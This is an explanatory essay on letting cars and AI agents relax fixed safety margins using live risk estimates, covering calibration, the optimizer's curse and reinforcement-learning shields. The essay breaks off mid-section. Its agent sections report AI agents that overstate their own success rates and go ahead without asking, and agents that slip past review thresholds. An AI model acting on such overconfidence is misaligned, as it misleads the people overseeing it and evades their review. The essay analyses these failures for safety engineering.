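# When AI agents use live risk estimates to relax fixed safety margins

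## What is a fixed safety margin, and what would replace it?

A safety margin is spare distance, strength or time that designers add to a system so that it survives worse conditions than they expect. Bridges can bear more than their rated load, controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a careful driver leaves extra space behind the car in front. Traditionally, the designer chose a fixed margin, which applied in good and bad conditions alike. Some cars, robots and software agents now estimate how dangerous their situation is while they run, and reduce the margin when the estimated risk is low.

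A self-driving car might always leave enough room to stop on a wet road even if the car ahead brakes as hard as a car can. The gap depends on both cars' speeds, the reaction time and the assumed braking. It is a *fixed margin* because someone set it at design time for bad conditions, and the car keeps it even on a dry, quiet motorway. If the car also had a rain sensor and a model of what the driver ahead is likely to do, it could compute, many times a second, the probability of a collision at a given gap. That probability is a *live risk estimate*, and the component that produces it is the *estimator*. (In a software agent, the estimator may be the agent itself or a separate model.) If the gap shrinks when the estimate falls and grows when it rises, the car has an *adaptive margin*. Its designers may still set a *fixed floor*, a minimum gap of, say, ten metres that the car must keep whatever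 the estimate.

A shorter gap may be better or worse for *net safety*, which means total expected harm. This takes into account the collisions a gap prevents, the collisions it causes when it is long and other drivers cut into it, and the effects of any change in how people drive because of it.

### What the margin is there for

Engineers express the reserve either as a safety factor, which is a multiple, or as a safety margin in the narrow sense, which is an added amount. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the largest load it will meet in practice, while the minimum distance between aircraft is a safety margin. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives the standard list of what such reserves guard against: loads higher or materials worse than anyone foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, such as design mistakes.

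All of these have counterparts on the road. The car ahead may brake harder than usual, and the tyres may be worn. The theory may also be wrong. A formula that assumes the car ahead slows by braking will fail if that car hits a stationary lorry and stops far more abruptly than brakes could stop it. Someone may also have entered the wrong friction value.

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with a probability distribution, but they have little or no data on the extreme values, which matter most. Suppose samples of a material have a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The gamma and lognormal distributions can both match those figures exactly, and both put roughly 15% of samples below a strength of 80. But the gamma distribution puts about 47 samples in a million below 40, while the lognormal puts about 3 there. An ordinary test programme will never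 collect enough samples to tell the two apart. Engineers call this problem distribution arbitrariness, and Hansson considers it a major reason for using safety factors even against dangers that engineers would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities.

Errors of theory are even harder to account for. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and uncertainty when they are not, and a mistake in the designer's own model clearly falls under uncertainty. Hansson writes that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

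Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that probabilistic design should complement safety factors rather than replace them. Probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance and size of losses, is good for setting priorities and measuring the effect of safety measures. In most applications, though, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable against dangers to which no one can assign a meaningful probability.

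*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues instead that engineers should use the probability of failure. The safety factor is the ratio of resistance to load, and both vary, so the factor has a distribution, and a single value such as 2 only marks roughly where the middle of that distribution lies. This argument has force, because two bridges with the same factor can differ greatly in their chance of collapse if one of them has much more variable traffic. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell suggest a way to reconcile the two views. They treat a safety-factor rule as a method of deciding on incomplete data, useful to people who cannot or will not put off the decision, and not as a definition of the right decision. On that reading, a margin may give way when better information arrives, which is what a live estimate is meant to provide.

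Hansson answers such promises with the example of a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous. This argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which cost money but do little harm. However, it doesn't establish how many to fit, and it is weaker when the extra protection is itself a hazard, as unnecessary hard braking can be in a car.

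A live estimate can replace some of what a margin does. A sensor that reports a dry road removes a known source of variation, so the metres the designer added for rain no longer serve their stated purpose. But the sensor doesn't show whether the designer's formula is right. Because the margin is a single number that doesn't separate the allowance for rain from the allowance for the designer's mistakes, reducing it on a dry road also reduces the protection against those mistakes.

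### The proposal to design for the actual case

Weiss and Trapp (2019) make the best-known case for adaptive margins in safety engineering in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that nobody can predict how an autonomous system will behave in every situation, so established methods rely on very strict worst-case assumptions that make such systems impossible to develop at reasonable cost. They propose dynamic safety management instead, in which the system assesses its own safety as it runs and optimises its performance against the risk of its current situation.

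*Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025), a set of slides by the director of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, shows how the worst situation can set a car's safety requirement for all situations. Engineers rate each possible failure, in each driving situation, by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control the outcome and how badly people could be hurt. These ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorously the engineers must guard against the failure. In Trapp's example, a cruise control accelerates by itself. On a motorway this rates level B, since drivers can easily correct it. In a city, with the car stopping at a pedestrian crossing, it rates the stricter level C. The safety goal (no unintended acceleration above 2 metres per second squared for more than a second) therefore carries level C everywhere. A car that could establish at runtime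 that it was on a motorway could work to level B there.

The slides also give a braking example, in which the distance falls from 24.1 metres to 9.6 metres when the car estimates what other road users intend and what would happen if that estimate is wrong. Trapp adds that designers have begun to mix comfort into their safety limits by basing gaps on the deceleration passengers find pleasant, even though the brakes can slow the car much faster.

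To support the claim that worst-case design makes vehicles slow, Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles fast and safe* cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and pilot studies by German carmakers in which passengers found automated vehicles slow and hesitant. This is decent evidence of hesitation but weaker evidence that fixed margins cause it, since poor perception or an overcautious route planner would produce the same complaint. Even if fixed margins do make vehicles slower and more expensive, that doesn't show that an adaptive margin would lower total harm. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) touch on this in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, where they remark that overly cautious driving does not necessarily improve safety and may even reduce it.

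### Inside one estimator

*CUBICS* (2026) points out that most runtime monitors report only whether a constraint has been violated, without a probability. The estimator in *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), built at Vanderbilt University, instead outputs the expected accident rate, given what the system can currently observe about itself and its surroundings.

The work begins at design time with a bow-tie diagram. Threats on the left lead to a single "top event" in the middle, the moment when control of the hazard is lost, and consequences are on the right. Barriers along the connecting lines may stop the sequence. For a self-driving car, the group drew two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The barrier against each is the neural network that drives the car, which should detect the obstacle and slow down. If it does not, the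 car approaches the obstacle too fast, which is the top event. A radar-based emergency brake is the one remaining barrier between the top event and the consequence, a collision.

Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for how often the two threats arise per minute, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ for the probability that each barrier works in the present state. Then:

rate of top event = *r*₁(1 − *b*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *b*₂)

rate of collision = rate of top event × (1 − *b*₃)

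In an invented example, pedestrians appear 0.5 times a minute and vehicles once a minute. The network handles 90% of each, and the emergency brake catches 80% of the rest. The top event then occurs 0.15 times a minute and a collision 0.03 times. If dirt on the cameras cuts the network's success to 60%, the collision rate rises fourfold, to 0.12. If the radar also fails and the brake catches nothing, the rate is 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the barriers fail independently of one another once the state is known, which the group openly assumes.

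The barrier probabilities come from simulation. To measure how well the network handles vehicles ahead, the group ran 300 scenes in which those vehicles were the only threat, while varying the weather and faults. If the top event occurred in *k* of the *n* scenes with, for example, a blurred left camera, they set the barrier's probability of success in that condition at 1 − (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep this probability below 1 even when no failures were recorded.

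On the road, monitors supply the state. Six detectors check whether each of three cameras is blurred or blocked, and another neural network scores how far the current scene differs from the driving network's training images. Rain lowers the probability that the emergency brake succeeds, and a radar failure sets that probability to zero. ReSonAte recomputes the collision rate λ in every control cycle and can convert it into the probability of at least one collision within a time *t*, which is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

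The group tested the estimator in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on 608 simulated scenes with varying weather, glare and camera faults. Collisions were frequent, averaging 0.829 a minute, or a 56% chance of at least one. ReSonAte's changing rates fitted the outcomes better than a static estimate that used this average for every scene, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. On average, the live estimate gave what actually happened in each scene about 5% more probability. The gain is modest, but the static estimate was hard to beat because it was calculated from the same collisions it had to predict. When ReSonAte estimated more than one collision a minute, it tended to overestimate, which is safer than underestimating.

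The result has two limitations. The test included only kinds of faults that the group had built detectors for, and those detectors were very accurate, so it shows only how the estimator performs on foreseen faults. The monitors also lengthened the control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, although the risk calculation itself takes 0.3 milliseconds. If the controller has to wait for the monitors, a car at 50 km/h travels an extra 2.7 metres during the added time.

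In a second simulation, an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. These changes were in the right direction, but Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked the values against actual collisions over many runs.

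### Tighten, relax to a floor, or replace

How the vehicle uses ReSonAte's risk estimate matters as much as the estimate's accuracy. When the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the car stops or the underwater vehicle surfaces. A low estimate does not let either vehicle go faster or pass closer than its ordinary safeguards allow. An estimate that is too low leaves those safeguards in place, while one that is too high causes a needless stop, which does little harm under water but can be dangerous in a traffic lane. The CARLA results therefore support using a live estimate as an additional alarm, but they do not show what would happen if the car drove closer whenever the estimate was low.

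Other designs let a low estimate relax the safeguard as far as a fixed floor. In Schneider and colleagues' scheme, a risk manager adjusts parameters that designers would otherwise fix, such as following distances, and a vehicle may continue with a minor fault if the fault is harmless in the present situation. A conventional "last layer of defense" is responsible for safety and ideally rarely has to act. Trapp divides the work in a similar way. A "safety player" provides only the last line of defense, while a "counter-player" outside the safety-critical path uses AI, cloud data and messages from other vehicles to maximize the system's performance. The safety player sends the counter-player an alertness value between 0 and 1 so that it can adjust before the safety player has to intervene. In these designs, a bad estimate can reduce the usual margin only as far as the floor, provided the estimate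 has no influence on the floor. If the risk manager adjusts parameters that belong to the last layer itself, the floor moves with the estimate and no longer limits the effect of a bad one.

In the most ambitious use, the estimate replaces the safeguard: the system acts whenever the computed risk is acceptable, with no other protection if the computation is wrong. Proposals for AI agents come close to this. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a principle by Marín and Chaudhary under which an agent may act only when its capacity exceeds an estimated bound on unobserved risk by a safety margin. Because that margin is added to an estimate, the rule can permit a harmful action if the estimated bound is too low by more than the margin. *CENTRY* also describes a framework by Pan and Hou that matches the intensity of review to the risk of an agent's task. This relaxes a safeguard if the lowest-risk tier still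 gets some review, but replaces it if that tier gets none.

Some designs combine a fixed limit with a live estimate. Trapp, in Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), imagines a driverless shuttle in a crowd. Above 5 km/h, it stops as soon as a pedestrian comes too close. Once it is standing among people, that rule would keep it there for good, so it switches to another rule, under which it monitors whether people are paying attention and edges into the gaps as they move aside. An estimate of human attention has replaced the stopping rule, but the shuttle must still not get too close to anyone. Trapp considers it essential that engineers worked out both rules beforehand and judged them safe enough. The vehicle only selects between the rules and never decides how much risk is acceptable, which he thinks people should decide.

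### Holding a system to the risk its regulator approved

A rival school measures risk during operation for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to confirm that a system stays at the level of risk approved for it. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) of NASA's Ames Research Center use "dynamic assurance" to mean continued, justified confidence that it does. They cite Trapp and Weiss's proposal as a variant that trades safety against performance from one situation to the next, and warn that such trades can start practical drift. Practical drift is the gradual loss of safety margins through small operational compromises, each of which looks harmless because no accident follows.

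Their illustration, with made-up numbers, is an aircraft that taxis itself along the runway centreline using a camera and a neural network. A barrier should disengage the network when the markings disappear, and it did so in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To get more aircraft through, operators then let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. Judged by the original standard, the barrier now fails in four of ten taxi runs. Pooling tests and operations gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. Combined with a revised figure for how often markings are obscured, this raises the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the official risk category remains "low". If the operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and beyond the approved target. This could happen before any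 accident alerts them to the increased risk.

The example also shows that the choice of which number to monitor matters. Denney and Pai had proposed an alarm at more than two barrier failures in ten runs. The first relaxation would have triggered it immediately, even though the broad risk category did not change. The pooled 71% success rate also overstates how well the loosened barrier worked, because most of the data come from tests before it was loosened. In the ten runs after the change, the barrier worked 60% of the time.

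Denney and Pai write that a framework like theirs must also determine which mitigations, if any, operators may legitimately relax without making the system less safe. They leave that problem to later work.

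## When does relaxing a margin reduce total harm?

Denney and Pai leave open the problem of which safeguards operators can relax without making the system less safe. Anyone who can estimate six quantities can answer it with arithmetic. In the example of the car that keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead, a share *p* of cases are dangerous because the vehicle ahead is about to brake hard. The expected harm in a dangerous case is *h*ₛ if the car has kept the long gap and *h*ᵣ, which is larger, if it has shortened the gap. The long gap also causes harm *c* each time it applies, because other drivers cut into it.

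The remaining two quantities describe the estimator's mistakes. Its miss rate *m* is the share of dangerous cases that it rates as safe, causing the car to shorten the gap when it shouldn't. Its false-block rate *f* is the share of harmless cases that it rates as dangerous, causing the car to keep the long gap unnecessarily.

| Case | Estimator's rating | Share of all cases | Harm with fixed margin | Harm with adaptive margin |
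|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | dangerous | *p*(1 − *m*) | *h*ₛ + *c* | *h*ₛ + *c* |
| Dangerous | safe | *pm* | *h*ₛ + *c* | *h*ᵣ |
| Harmless | dangerous | (1 − *p*)*f* | *c* | *c* |
| Harmless | safe | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) | *c* | 0 |

The two designs differ only where the estimator gives a rating of "safe". There, relaxing adds *h*ᵣ − *h*ₛ − *c* in each dangerous case and saves *c* in each harmless one. Total harm therefore falls when

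*p* · *m* · (*h*ᵣ − *h*ₛ − *c*) < (1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*) · *c*

This condition assumes that relaxing the margin does no harm in cases that really are safe. If a short gap does a little harm even in those cases, that amount is subtracted from the *c* on the right. The condition also treats *p* as fixed, so it needs another term if people respond to better protection by taking more risks.

Suppose *p* is 0.01, *m* is 0.1, *f* is 0.05 and the difference between *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ is 100 units of harm. In 100,000 cases, 1,000 are dangerous, and the estimator misses 100 of them. The other 99,000 are harmless, and it recognises 94,050 of them. Relaxing the gap adds 100 × (100 − *c*) units of harm in the missed cases and prevents 94,050 × *c* units in the recognised harmless ones. These amounts are equal when *c*, the harm the long gap does per use, is about 0.11. The adaptive gap prevents about 8,800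 units overall if *c* is 0.2, but adds about 5,300 if *c* is 0.05.

The break-even *c* is much more sensitive to misses than to false blocks. Doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% raises it to 0.21. The false-block rate would have to rise from 5% to about 50% to have a similar effect.

### Margins that cost only time, and margins that people ignore

If keeping a margin takes only time or money, *c* is zero, and so is the right-hand side of the condition. The left-hand side can't be negative, so relaxing such a margin can never improve safety if everyone always obeys it. In Hansson's lifeboat example, leaving the lifeboats off the ship saves a great deal of money but doesn't save any lives.

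Relaxing a margin may still be worthwhile when it doesn't reduce total harm, because it can save labour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an AI agent's actions a human should review to minimise the combined cost of reviews and expected harm from unreviewed actions. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, the lowest-cost policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. That share drops to 8% when the harm is 0.8 of the review cost, and to zero when the harm exceeds it. If reviews work as intended, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed does more harm than reviewing them all, but in this model the saved labour outweighs the added harm.

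The result changes if people ignore the margin in practice. A user who must approve every command soon starts clicking "approve" without reading, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. If the user approves 30% of dangerous commands, the fixed margin has a 30% miss rate. An estimator that misses 10% then does better even with *c* at zero, provided that the commands it flags do not run.

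That proviso matters a lot when flagged commands go back to the same user. If the user is more careful now that prompts are rare, and approves only 5% of the flagged dangerous commands, the overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. If the user still approves 30% of them, the miss rate is 37%, which is worse than before. In this example, the adaptive system is safer only if the user approves fewer than about 22% of the dangerous commands that the estimator flags. Developers of coding agents have begun to measure both the user's attention and the estimator's misses for their permission checkers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* also recommends checking a list of forbidden actions, which is a fixed floor, before any rule that approves low-risk actions.

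### From error rates to a threshold

Equivalently, relaxing the margin reduces total harm when the fraction of relaxed cases that are dangerous is below a threshold of *c*/(*h*ᵣ − *h*ₛ). In the example, 100 of the 94,150 cases in which the car relaxes its gap are dangerous, or roughly one in 940, so *c* must be more than about 1/940 of *h*ᵣ − *h*ₛ. If the estimator outputs a probability, the agent can apply the same test to each case and relax the margin only when the probability of danger is below that threshold.

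Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI forecasting model, says that someone who can prepare for a storm at cost C, and would otherwise lose L, should prepare whenever the probability of the storm exceeds C/L. Doctors use the rule in reverse, to infer from a patient's choices how he weighs one harm against another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

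*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that an agent minimises expected loss by acting without asking only when its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. If an error is 50 times as bad as a question, the agent should be at least 98% sure before acting without asking. A higher or lower threshold increases expected loss. The proof requires the agent's probabilities to be accurate, and a single threshold also requires every error to be equally bad. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) disputes the assumption that errors are equally bad, noting that opening the wrong file, for instance, may be easy to reverse. A 2% chance of opening the wrong file and a 2% chance of deleting it call for different safeguards, so the system has to estimate the size of the harm as well as its probability.

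### Calibration

An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 1% of the cases it rates at 1% go wrong. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels of calibration in medical risk models. Mean calibration requires only that the average estimate equal the overall rate of events. Weak calibration also requires that the estimates are not, in general, too extreme or too moderate. Moderate calibration requires estimates to match actual frequencies at every level of estimated risk. Strong calibration requires them to match for every combination of inputs, which the researchers consider utopian.

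A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two heart-disease models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With treatment starting at a 20% risk, one model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated risk. A car that overestimated risk in this way would keep its long gap too often. Underestimates are more dangerous for an adaptive margin, and a model can underestimate some risks even when its estimates are accurate on average.

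In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous. The estimator rates 9,000 cases at 0.1% and the other 1,000 at 9.1%, so it predicts 100 dangerous cases and its mean calibration is perfect. But 45 of the dangerous cases are in the low-rated group, so that group's true risk is 0.5%. With *c* at 0.2 and *h*ᵣ − *h*ₛ at 100, relaxing the gap reduces expected harm only when the risk is below 0.2%. The car therefore relaxes its gap in all 9,000 low-rated cases. Based on the estimates, this should prevent a net 900 units of harm, but it adds 2,700.

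This pattern is common. A model fitted too closely to limited data tends to give estimates that are too extreme in both directions, so its estimates for low-risk cases are too low. *Perioperative risk scores*, a paper on predicting complications of surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 0% for a group of patients in which 25% have the complication.

It is also hard to detect at low risk estimates, where adaptive margins operate. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If one in 940 relaxed cases is dangerous, as in the first example, engineers would need about 188,000 relaxed cases to observe 200 dangerous ones.

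Some AI agents are not calibrated even on average. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that Google's Gemini, after finishing its tasks, put its chance of having succeeded at 77% on average, but its true success rate was 22%. If an error does four times as much harm as a question, an agent should act without asking when its chance of success is at least 75%, so one that estimates 77% will go ahead. At a true success rate of 22%, going ahead does about three times as much expected harm as asking. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models remained overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks, although some, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, became much less so after seeing their own past failures.

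### Why low estimates are usually too low

An estimator that is unbiased overall will still underestimate risk, on average, in the cases where the system relaxes the margin, because the system relaxes it only when the estimate is low. Suppose the true risk is 2, 3 or 4 in 1,000, each equally often. The estimator is equally likely to be exactly right, 1 in 1,000 too low or 1 in 1,000 too high, so its errors average zero. Let *c* be 0.22 and *h*ᵣ − *h*ₛ be 100, so that relaxing the margin reduces total harm when the risk is below 2.2 in 1,000.

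In 9,000 such cases, the system relaxes the margin 3,000 times, whenever it estimates the risk at 1 or 2 in 1,000. In a third of these 3,000 cases the estimate is 1 and the true risk is 2, in another third both are 2, and in the rest the estimate is 2 and the true risk is 3. The average true risk is therefore 2.33 in 1,000, which is 40% higher than the average estimate of 1.67. The system kept the margin whenever it overestimated the risk, so all the errors in these 3,000 cases are underestimates. Based on the estimates, relaxing the margin would prevent 160 units of harm, but based on the true risks it adds 40.

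James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their examples and gives a short proof. In terms of risk, an agent compares several actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. The chosen action's estimated risk is no higher than the safest action's, and its true risk is no lower. Its estimate must therefore understate its true risk by at least as much as the safest action's estimate does. Since the safest action's estimate is right on average, the chosen action's estimate is, on average, no higher than its true risk.

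The shortfall grows with the number of actions the agent compares. If all the actions are equally risky and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of two estimates is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the lowest of three by 0.85 and the lowest of ten by 1.54. The shortfall is smaller when the true risks differ, but Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) shows that it shrinks more slowly than they first reported. With three options whose true values are two standard deviations apart, the decision maker picks the best one 92% of the time and still overestimates its value by 0.21 standard deviations, about four times the figure they first published.

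The decision to relax a margin usually depends on whether an estimate passes a threshold, not on which of several options looks best. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, shows that the same bias arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate passes a threshold, and considers this the most general form of the effect. The decisions need not be bad, but a naive estimate of their total value will be too optimistic, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains. So if a system relaxes its margin thousands of times a day, the sum of its own risk estimates is poor evidence of how safe it is. Near the break-even point, the bias is also enough to make the decisions themselves harmful, as it did in the example.

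The bias also favours situations where the risk estimates are least accurate, since large errors produce the most extreme estimates. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities that were equally good on average, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate came from that half 93% of the time, and a donor who ignored that half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who considered all 30. By the same logic, a car whose risk estimates are noisier in fog will get some of its lowest readings there.

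Researchers have measured this bias in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping total harm below a limit. The agent learns to predict the future harm from its actions and adjusts its behaviour to lower the predicted harm. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of two standard methods with the true harm, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. Both methods consistently underestimated the harm, so dangerous states looked safe and the agents exceeded their limits. The errors also spread, because the agent uses its prediction for one state to learn the predictions for the states that lead to it.

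One remedy is to add a fixed amount to every prediction, but when Gao and colleagues tried this, adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. They had more success with a memory of unsafe states, which raises the predicted cost only when the agent is in a similar state. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead trains several predictors independently and uses an upper bound on the cost, which is higher where the predictors disagree.

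Using several estimators helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging their estimates reduces random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's but leaves the panel almost as biased. Shared errors also cause more harm when an agent checks options against a threshold than when it compares them with each other. If every risk estimate is too low by the same amount, the agent still picks the safest option because the ranking doesn't change, but more options fall below a fixed threshold.

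Engineers can introduce the same bias when choosing a threshold if they try many on one set of data and report the best result. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) calculates the value of its warnings from how often ice forms, how often the model catches it and how often the model raises a false alarm. It describes its figures as the most value the forecasts could provide at the best threshold tried, not what a threshold chosen in advance would achieve.

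### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own answer was to treat each estimate with a measured amount of scepticism. The decision maker starts from a prior, an expectation formed before seeing the estimate, and moves the estimate towards it:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

where α = 1/(1 + (spread of errors/spread of true values)²)

If the errors are half as spread out as the true values, α is 0.8 and the estimate keeps most of its weight, but α falls to 0.2 if the errors are twice as spread out. In titotal's simulation, this correction made overestimates and underestimates of the winning charity equally common.

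The correction also works in the margin example. The true risks there average 3 in 1,000 and have the same spread as the errors, so α is one half. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 becomes 2, and an estimate of 2 becomes 2.5, which are the average true risks for cases with those estimates. The corrected estimator is calibrated at each level of risk, and the selection effect disappears. The system now relaxes the margin 1,000 times instead of 3,000, and total harm falls by 20 units rather than rising by 40.

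This is a good reply to the claim that selection makes live estimates useless, but it depends on a sound prior. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and titotal points out that nobody observes the true values, only estimates that mix real differences with errors. The correction is most convincing where there are many records of similar decisions. Meta runs online experiments on a large scale, and in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) used data-driven priors to reduce the exaggeration in the measured effects of changes the company had selected for launch. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that such corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably especially so after selection.

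Rare accidents provide much less data than online experiments. A prior based on a summer's driving would also pull a car's estimates on an icy road in the wrong direction. An average and a spread are little help in estimating extremes, as Hansson's two distributions showed.

### Many small risks

A risk that looks negligible in one decision may be close to a certainty over a year. If each relaxed decision has an independent probability *r* of causing an accident, the probability of at least one accident in *n* decisions is

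1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If an agent takes 200 unreviewed actions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious damage, the chance that it causes serious damage at least once in a day is about 2%. Over 250 working days, or 50,000 actions, that chance rises to 99.3%.

This doesn't change the break-even condition, because the harm that relaxing prevents also grows with the number of decisions. It matters when one accident would be intolerable, since a limit that seems strict for a single action may be far too loose for a year of them. Bias in the estimates also biases the total. If the estimated risk is 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one accident in 100 decisions should be 9.5%, but if the true risk is 40% higher, as in the selection example, it is 13%.

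The formula also assumes that the decisions fail independently. If one blocked camera spoils hundreds of decisions in a row, accidents cluster, so a year without any is more likely than the formula suggests, and a bad year is much worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* separates the error in a combined risk estimate into a part due to miscalibrated steps and a part due to dependence between steps, and notes that the two can act in opposite directions. A combined estimate may therefore look accurate only because the two errors cancel.

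*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models the harm from each unreviewed action as rising with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because an agent builds on its own unchecked errors. In that case, a miss rate measured while humans review most actions will understate the harm once they review only a few.

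## Can a shield let a learning agent take some risk and still keep it safe?

People usually want to limit the risk of a whole trip or year, but a safeguard has to check one action at a time. Researchers have studied this mismatch closely in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward or penalty. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one run from start to finish is an *episode*.

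The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot crossing an icy yard, the state might be its position. A step north might succeed 90% of the time and send the robot sliding east the other 10%. If engineers mark some states as bad, such as the bottom of a pit, they can calculate the probability that an agent following a given policy ever reaches one.

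### Training with a limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning can make such an agent safer by changing what it learns. It assigns a cost to harmful events and limits the agent's expected total cost. A common method multiplies the cost by a penalty weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight when the cost exceeds the limit. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the main methods and observes that all of them constrain an expectation. A limit of 0.05 collisions per episode therefore permits either one collision in every 20 episodes or five collisions in one episode out of every 100. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that experimenters can only estimate the expected cost, since measuring it exactly would take infinitely many runs.

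The agent can also exceed the limit while it learns. It has no data on an action's cost until it tries that action, and the penalty weight rises only after the cost is already too high. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations in one family of methods to exploration that ignores cost and to biased cost estimates. Gao and colleagues measured this bias. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), constrained training makes unsafe proposals rarer but cannot certify that any individual action is safe, so a system still needs protection while it runs. A *shield* provides this protection by checking whether each proposed action is safe and blocking or replacing any that fail the check.

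### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that blocks every action from which an accident could become unavoidable. One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

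The designers of a shield supply a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. It finds every position from which the agent can still avoid an accident, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent in those positions. The game for the water tank has 602 positions. The shield can either list the safe actions before the agent chooses or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

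Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent cannot break the safety rule, however badly it behaves, and that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation. Both guarantees hold from the first step of training. In a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end, while the shielded agent never crashed. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests.

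The proof assumes that the model covers everything the environment can do. The shield must also stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if they cause no harm in practice.

A classical shield is a fixed margin based on the worst behaviour the model allows. It suits a water tank, because the flows have hard limits. On an icy yard, where almost any step could send the agent sliding towards the pit, it may block most of the actions the agent would otherwise take, and sometimes no policy has zero risk.

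### A threshold for each step

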